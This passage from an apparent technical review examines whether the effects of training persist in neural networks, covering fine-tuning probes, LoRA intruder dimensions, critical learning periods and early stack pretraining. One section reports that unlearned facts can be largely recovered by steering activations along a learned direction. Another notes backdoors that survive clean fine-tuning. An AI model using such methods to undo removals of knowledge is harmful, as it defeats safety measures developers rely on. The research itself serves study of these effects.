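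The other main task, judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", had the opposite result. Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, but base Apertus tended to rank them the wrong way round, with a $d'$ of −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 4.54, the highest possible score. Fine-tuning also corrected most of OLMo 2's answers, but in that model it changed the representation of the statement itself. When Laubrock copied only the fine-tuned activations for the statement into layer 12 of the base model, the base model gained 82% of the improvement. The same procedure transferred at most 23% in Apertus, so "changed readout" describes Apertus much better than OLMo 2.

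Fine-tuning can redirect the readout with little data. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 news articles labelled as human or AI. On newspaper texts from a different source, $d'$ reached 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random. Probe results at the text changed little. The same training lowered $d'$ to −0.58 on chat messages, because the cues that identify AI news articles don't identify AI chat messages.

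### Unlearning that a single direction can undo

Unlearning methods try to remove chosen facts from a model without retraining it from scratch. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. The researchers taught the models facts about 200 invented authors, then trained them to reply "I don't know" to questions about two of those authors. For the Qwen model taught in English, unlearning in English lowered the score from 93% to 3%.

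The activations for the same question before and after unlearning stayed closely aligned through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the late ones. This suggested that the model could still retrieve the facts but no longer turned them into answers.

To test this, Xiang and colleagues had a copy of the model unlearn different authors and recorded the direction $g$ in which its activations moved. In the original unlearned model, they then shifted the activations the opposite way in three consecutive layers:

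$$h_{\text{new}} = h-\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, g$$

Without further training, this recovered about half of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random directions recovered much less. Since $g$ came from questions about other authors, it could hardly have supplied the missing facts, so the unlearned weights must still have held many of them. Xiang and colleagues chose the strength $\alpha$ using the forgotten questions, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what someone without the answers would recover.

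The facts also seem to be partly shared between languages. A Qwen model that had learned them in Turkish answered only 11% of the questions correctly in English. Yet when it unlearned them in English, its Turkish score fell by 55 percentage points.

These results probably don't justify saying that the early layers stay intact. Anisotropy tends to keep cosines between activations high anyway, so a high cosine is weak evidence that a layer is unchanged. In a plot of the two main axes of variation, the unlearned model's activations for Chinese questions had separated from the earlier activations by layer 10. The unlearned models also didn't return to the arrangement they had before learning about the authors.

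Xiang and colleagues place most of the change in late layers, while Laubrock's results from combined models point to early and middle ones. The studies differed in both training and measurement. Xiang and colleagues used cosines, which show where activations have moved furthest, while Laubrock joined two models to find which weights are enough to produce a change. A small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones, so late layers may show the largest difference even if the cause is in an earlier layer.

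### Marks that fine-tuning makes itself

Fine-tuning can also add a distinctive mark of its own. Developers often save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. The new weights are

$$W = W_0+\gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. The product $BA$ can act along only $r$ independent directions, and $r$ is often as small as 16.

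Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the main directions of weight matrices before and after training. Any matrix splits into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called its singular value. They call a direction $y$ of the new matrix an intruder dimension if it is nearly perpendicular to every direction $x_i$ of the old one:

$$\max_i \cos(y,x_i)<\varepsilon$$

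where $\varepsilon$ is a chosen threshold. This is possible even though the old directions fill the whole space, because in so many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to each of them. Intruders often appeared among the ten strongest directions after LoRA and almost never after full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely.

Intruders also caused forgetting. In a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse.

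When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, on six tasks in turn, each task added its own intruder dimensions, and they accumulated. They therefore persisted in the weights through a few more rounds of fine-tuning, but the experiment didn't test them against another long stretch of pretraining. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning after one task but more over the whole sequence.

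Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update must be to create an intruder. They assume that the update points in a random direction relative to the existing ones. For a square matrix with $p$ singular values $\sigma_i$, the critical strength is

$$\bar\theta=\left(\frac1p\sum_i\frac{z_0}{z_0^2-\sigma_i^2}\right)^{-1}$$

where $z_0$ is slightly larger than the largest singular value. If the strongest direction of $BA$ has strength $\sigma_1(BA)$, an intruder should appear when someone multiplies the trained update by

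$$s^*=\frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

A value of 2 means the update would have to be twice as strong to cross the threshold, and a value below 1 means it has already crossed it.

In 18 fine-tuned models, the formula predicted the threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of the weight matrices. Using each model's median measured threshold for all its matrices would have scored 83%, but that method requires measuring the thresholds first and doesn't identify which matrices are at risk. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, the formula ranked them correctly 89% of the time. Real intruders typically appeared at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted, partly because trained updates don't point in random directions.

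The thresholds also indicated roughly when a model would start to forget. Xie and Alanwar scaled each trained update up or down and measured perplexity on encyclopedia text:

| Fine-tuned model | Median measured threshold | Perplexity at trained strength | Perplexity at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.65 | 9.7 | 9,092 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 1.74 | 7.2 | 13.7 |
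| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 3.80 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

In this Mistral model, 91% of the matrices already had intruders at the trained strength. Halving the learning rate reduced that to 27%. Full fine-tuning stayed 100 to 200 times below the threshold in the two models tested, because it spread its change over more than 300 directions rather than a few.

An intruder is therefore better evidence of the training method than of the data. It suggests that someone applied a strong low-rank update, whatever the examples were. A model without intruders may still have changed, since full fine-tuning on a single task caused more forgetting with almost no intruders. Intruders are also directions in the weights, whereas post-training changes the effective rank of activations.

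### Common rules and rare documents

Most of this evidence concerns things the models had learned thoroughly. Even the rarest rules in the artificial grammar, those at the top level, each appeared about 890,000 times in pretraining. French made up about half the sentences in the bilingual corpus. The facts about invented authors were closer to an anomaly, but the models had learned them well enough to answer over 80% of the questions in the language in which they had learned them. Speck and Shepard's models were trained on a strange passage only once, which may not have been enough to form a representation for later training to preserve.

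Rare traces could also fade through random drift. *Octen-WebGR* used the cumulative learning rate to measure forgetting, which is appropriate if a steady gradient erases the traces. If random drift erases them, the sum of the squared learning rates should predict forgetting better. Comparing the two predictors on traces of single documents would show whether later data overwrites them or they drift away at random. The answer would matter for post-training, because at a tenth of the learning rate a trace would last ten times as many steps under a steady gradient and a hundred times as many under random drift.

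Backdoors that outlast clean fine-tuning show that a fairly small number of documents can create a lasting behaviour, but those experiments didn't track the representations behind it. The artificial grammar would allow a direct test because researchers can choose how often each rule appears. They could include one rule in only a few hundred of the 128 million pretraining sequences, train an otherwise identical model without it, and fine-tune both models on data that never uses the rule. Comparing the models' representation scores for that rule would show whether such limited exposure creates a representation and, if so, how long it remains after the behaviour disappears.

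## Whether early training still shows after long retraining

The bilingual text model in the previous section lost nearly all of its head start in French after 1,000 steps of training on English. Other researchers have looked for traces of early training after much longer retraining, mostly in networks that trained for thousands of updates on one kind of data before switching to another.

### A language that speech models lost

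*Lost but not erased* describes speech recognition models with 109 million parameters that trained on one language and then switched abruptly to another. The design imitates the experience of children adopted from abroad, who may have no memory of their first language but can relearn its sounds unusually quickly. In the main example, a model trained on German for 8,400 updates and then on French. The learning rate stayed constant after its initial rise, so a falling rate couldn't have preserved what the model learned from German by freezing the weights.

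Each model has an encoder, which turns sound into vectors, and a decoder, which turns the vectors into text. To track the loss of German, the researchers connected the changing encoder to the decoder they had saved before the switch to French. Within 4,000 updates, this combination predicted only 25.9% of German word pieces correctly, close to the 25.4% it got with shuffled input by guessing from the preceding text. The model learned French about as well as one trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7%). The German figure may exaggerate the loss, because the old decoder would also fail if the encoder had merely rotated its vectors.

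A comparison that ignores rotation found a small remainder. The researchers applied representational similarity analysis to 500 German recordings. In essence, they placed the switched model on a scale between two reference points:

$$\text{trace}=\frac{r(\text{switched},\text{German})-r(\text{French},\text{German})}{r(\text{same language})-r(\text{French},\text{German})}$$

Here $r$ is the rank correlation between two models' similarity tables, and "same language" means two models trained on the same language with different seeds. The trace stopped shrinking after about 15,000 updates on French and averaged 8.3% at the end (95% interval 2.9% to 13.7%). But a control model that had started with English instead of German scored 6.3% on the same German recordings (2.4% to 10.2%). The score therefore can't distinguish a memory of German from sound features that German and English share.

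The trace was almost entirely in the lowest four of the encoder's 12 layers. Linear probes for German speech sounds also had their largest advantage in those layers, with a smaller one in the middle layers. On average, the trace doubled as the first stage grew from 3,400 to 5,000 updates, then levelled off and declined slightly with longer first stages.

The relearning test isolated the effect of German far better than the similarity test did. When the researchers trained the models on German, the one that had started with German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model and 12.8% fewer than the English control, which implies that starting with English saved only about 2%. The control therefore had about an eighth of the German-first model's advantage, whereas in the similarity test it had scored three quarters as much as that model. The relearning test also shows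 that the trace affects how quickly the model learns, while two models could arrange recordings similarly without this affecting what either model does.

To locate the trace behind the faster relearning, the researchers swapped blocks of layers between the switched model and the French-only model, adapted the joins with 2,000 steps of French, and then trained both models on German. Swapping the lowest layers left the smallest gap between the two. The detailed results support only the loss of "a significant fraction" of the relearning advantage, although the abstract describes it as having disappeared. The researchers think the lowest layers resist change because all the higher layers depend on them.

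### Less encouraging results from text and speech

Text models that switch languages seem to forget more completely, at least in their outputs. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on 600 million tokens of one language and then on the same amount of another, with six passes through each dataset. After the switch, the models lost almost everything they had learned of the first language, even when they had made 48 passes through the first dataset. Mixing the first language into the second stage prevented the loss entirely. The study didn't measure how quickly the models could relearn the first language. Without that test, the speech models would also have seemed to forget German completely.

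*Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (Koga, Kando and Miyao, 2025) studied HuBERT, a speech model that learns from automatically generated labels instead of transcripts. It tested whether the model's vectors for two recordings of the same English sounds were closer together than those for different sounds. Models that trained longer on English before switching to Japanese or French tended to lose more of their ability to distinguish English sounds, while models that switched early improved.

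In the opposite direction, models that started with Japanese or French never matched English-only models, although both had the same 120,000 steps of English. This result doesn't meet this report's definition of persistence, because the labels for the English stage came from the model that had trained on the first language. The later training therefore kept reintroducing that language's influence.

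### Reversing the order of two tasks

A more basic question is whether the order in which a network learned things still shows later. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image networks to recognise handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights. One trained on the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other on 5–9 and then 0–4. Both then trained on all ten digits, with identical batches.

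Mutlu measured the remaining difference at two layers as

$$H=1-\frac{\mathrm{CKA}_1+\mathrm{CKA}_2}{2}$$

Within 10,000 shared updates, the two networks in 16 of the 20 pairs had accuracies of at least 97% and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The average $H$ for these pairs was still 0.139, and the two networks gave different answers for about 3% of the images. In five pairs that continued to 50,000 shared updates, $H$ was 0.190. Given enough labelled examples, new linear probes could identify the digits almost equally well from either network, so both networks still held the information but arranged it differently.

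The study lacks a baseline comparison between two networks that learned the digits in the same order but differed in one weight, or in the order of images within each stage. The representations of such networks would differ too. Kwok and colleagues found some difference in CKA even between copies so similar that blending their weights didn't raise the loss. We therefore don't know how much of the 0.139 comes from the order of the digits. The experiment shows that networks with different histories can reach the same accuracy with different representations, but not that the representations preserve that history.

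The closest thing to a baseline is *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021). Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. On a dataset of small photographs, this made pairs of networks disagree on 10.6% of images, compared with 10.7% when they varied every source of randomness. On handwritten digits, the figures were 0.30% and 0.56%. Mutlu's 3% is well above both digit figures, so the order may have had an effect. But the comparison is rough because their networks were more accurate and trained differently, and it covers the networks' answers rather than their representations.

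The rise to 0.190 is also a little odd, because we would expect an effect of training order to fade. The rise wasn't statistically clear, and the networks may simply have kept drifting apart. If Mutlu still has the trained networks, comparing them across pairs would help show whether the order left a recognisable trace. If it did, two networks with different starting weights should be more alike when they learned the digits in the same order than in opposite orders.

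### Critical periods in image networks

The best-known claim that early training has permanent effects comes from Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. They trained image classifiers on blurred pictures, then on sharp ones for another 160 epochs (passes through the data). Networks that got sharp pictures only after the first 40 to 60 epochs ended up much less accurate, with up to three times the normal error. Blurring the pictures for 40 epochs did the most damage when it started around epoch 30, and little or none when it started late. Achille and colleagues call this a critical period, by analogy with animals whose sight suffers permanently if they see poorly when young.

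The lasting damage depended heavily on the type of disturbance. Turning the pictures upside down or shuffling the labels had no lasting effect on accuracy. An upside-down cat has much the same edges and textures as an upright one, so the lower layers can keep most of what they have learned. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less damage than blurring them, perhaps because a network trained on blurred pictures learns that pictures have no fine detail, while it learns nothing about pictures from noise.

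Achille and colleagues explain the effect with Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. They track the total over all weights,

$$\mathrm{tr}(F)=\big\langle\lVert\nabla_w\ln p_w(y\mid x)\rVert^2\big\rangle$$

where the average is over images $x$ and labels $y$ drawn from the network's own predictions. This total rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the damage from a temporary blur followed a similar curve. Normally the middle layers held most of the information. After 100 epochs of blur, the top layers held more of it, and sharp pictures didn't reverse this. Achille and colleagues conclude that the network had lost its ability to reorganise. *Lost but not erased* cites the work as a parallel, but the evidence here concerns accuracy and weights, and Achille and colleagues didn't compare how the networks arranged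 the same pictures.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in networks with no nonlinear functions, so these periods don't require biology-like stages of development. Separate input pathways in these networks compete, as signals from two eyes might, and early damage to one pathway affects the learning of every feature. The effect depended mainly on the network's depth and the structure of the data.

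Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the main result but found a simpler cause for much of it. The learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, to 16% of its starting value after 60 epochs and 1.4% after 140. Networks that began with blurred pictures therefore still trained on sharp ones for the full 160 epochs, but with much smaller updates. When Pawlak reset the learning rate at the switch to sharp pictures, the gap in accuracy almost closed. In a related experiment, where networks began with only 1,000 sharp pictures, it closed completely.

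Achille and colleagues had tried to rule out this explanation by using a constant learning rate, and the critical period remained. But their constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiments, so those networks may also have been unable to move far enough. The falling rate can't explain the trace of German in the speech models, whose learning rate didn't fall.

Pawlak also degraded pictures from only some of the ten classes. The networks later often mistook pictures from the unaffected classes for members of the degraded ones, but they were no more likely to confuse the unaffected classes with one another. Overall accuracy could remain high, so measuring accuracy alone might miss this kind of damage.

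### A brief exercise before language

The strongest evidence from language models comes from *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026). Before training on web text, the models learned to track a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to be removed. After "push A, push B, pop, push C", for example, the stack holds A and C. This exercise made up only about 1% of the training tokens. The models, with 135 million and 360 million parameters, then trained on 2.7 billion and 7.2 billion tokens of web text, respectively, and were fine-tuned on questions that require several facts.

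The exercise raised the smaller model's score on one set of questions by 3.9 points out of 100. The improvement came from questions where each step depends on the previous answer. The models predicted ordinary text no better than models without the exercise, and the larger one did slightly worse. Shinnick and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of the smaller model from checkpoints throughout its training on web text. The copies that had started with the exercise scored higher at every checkpoint.

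Two of the comparisons make this result more convincing. In one, the models saw the same sequences of operations, but "pop" removed the oldest item instead of the newest. This version didn't produce the gains, so they came from something more specific than a warm-up of the weights. In the other, the smaller model did the stack exercise after the web text instead of before it, and the average gain disappeared, so the early exercise must have changed how the model learned from the text that followed.

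This is good evidence that a small amount of early training can have a lasting effect on what a language model can learn. As with relearning in the speech models, the effect appears only after further training. Shinnick and colleagues didn't measure representations, so the result doesn't show whether or where the geometry changed.

### A claim of irreversibility in preference training

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, makes a stronger claim about post-training. It concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference training. For each pair of responses, the loss is

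$$L=-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}}$$

where $m$ measures how much further training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Pollanen treats a higher $\beta$ as stronger pressure to satisfy the preferences, although in the standard derivation of DPO it also penalises departures from the original model more heavily.

One group of Mistral 7B models trained for 200 steps at $\beta=0.01$. A second group trained for 200 steps at $\beta=0.02$ and then for 200 at 0.01. On three logic questions, the average margin in favour of the right answers was 0.29 for the first group and $-0.12$ for the second. Pollanen concludes that training at the higher $\beta$ caused damage that lowering it didn't reverse.

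But the second group also trained for twice as many steps. Another 200 steps of preference training might have hurt logic at any setting, and Pollanen didn't train a group for 400 steps at 0.01 to check. With only five seeds, one statistical test gave a p-value of 0.032, while another, which uses only the ranks of the differences, gave 0.0625. The second test can't give a lower value with five pairs, so no result from five seeds could have met the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiment also ended 200 steps after the setting changed, which is too soon to call anything irreversible.

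### From long exposure to a single document

It is unclear how far the speech and image results apply to large language models. The lowest layers of a speech model process raw sound, and those of an image network process edges and textures. A language model receives tokens, so it has no direct equivalent of these layers. The image networks also trained on small datasets dozens of times, while language models train on most of their text only once or a few times. Trends in image networks don't always hold in language models. Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining made image networks less sensitive to small disturbances during fine-tuning, but sometimes made BERT and OLMo more sensitive.

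The bilingual text model, which is more like the models in question, kept almost none of its head start in French, whereas the speech models kept a usable trace of German. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the text model needed nearly as much training as a model that had never seen French, and that could still mean 14% less.

Pawlak's result suggests that timing matters in language models too. The learning rate is high early in pretraining, so training has plenty of opportunity to undo a disturbance that happens then. Post-training typically uses much lower rates, so it is less likely to reorganise whatever is in the model at the end of pretraining.

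The larger difference is in the amount of exposure. This table compares these studies with Speck and Shepard's experiment, in which GPT-2 models saw a single strange passage:

| Study | Early training | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| *Lost but not erased* | 3,400–8,400 updates | More than 15,000 updates |
| Achille and colleagues | About 16,000 updates for 40 epochs of blur | About 62,500 updates |
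| Mutlu | About 4,700 updates | Up to 50,000 updates |
| Shinnick and colleagues, smaller model | 5,000 updates | About 13,700 updates |
| Speck and Shepard | 194 tokens in one update | About 9,300 updates |

Even the stack exercise, the smallest early stage relative to the later training, contained about 40 million tokens, and every example taught the same skill. It was about 40,000 times as long as the strange 1,000-token document in the first section.

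Long exposure gives a network time to learn other things that depend on what it learned first. If the researchers' explanation for the speech models is right, the trace of German survived because the higher layers continued to use those low-level features for French. A network has little time to learn anything that depends on a single document. If the document's effect survives, it is more likely because later training rarely uses the weights the document changed. For the same reason, the embedding of an unused token can remain almost unchanged throughout training. The persistence of an early language is therefore weak evidence that the effect of a strange document would persist, and the forgetting of a language doesn't rule it out.
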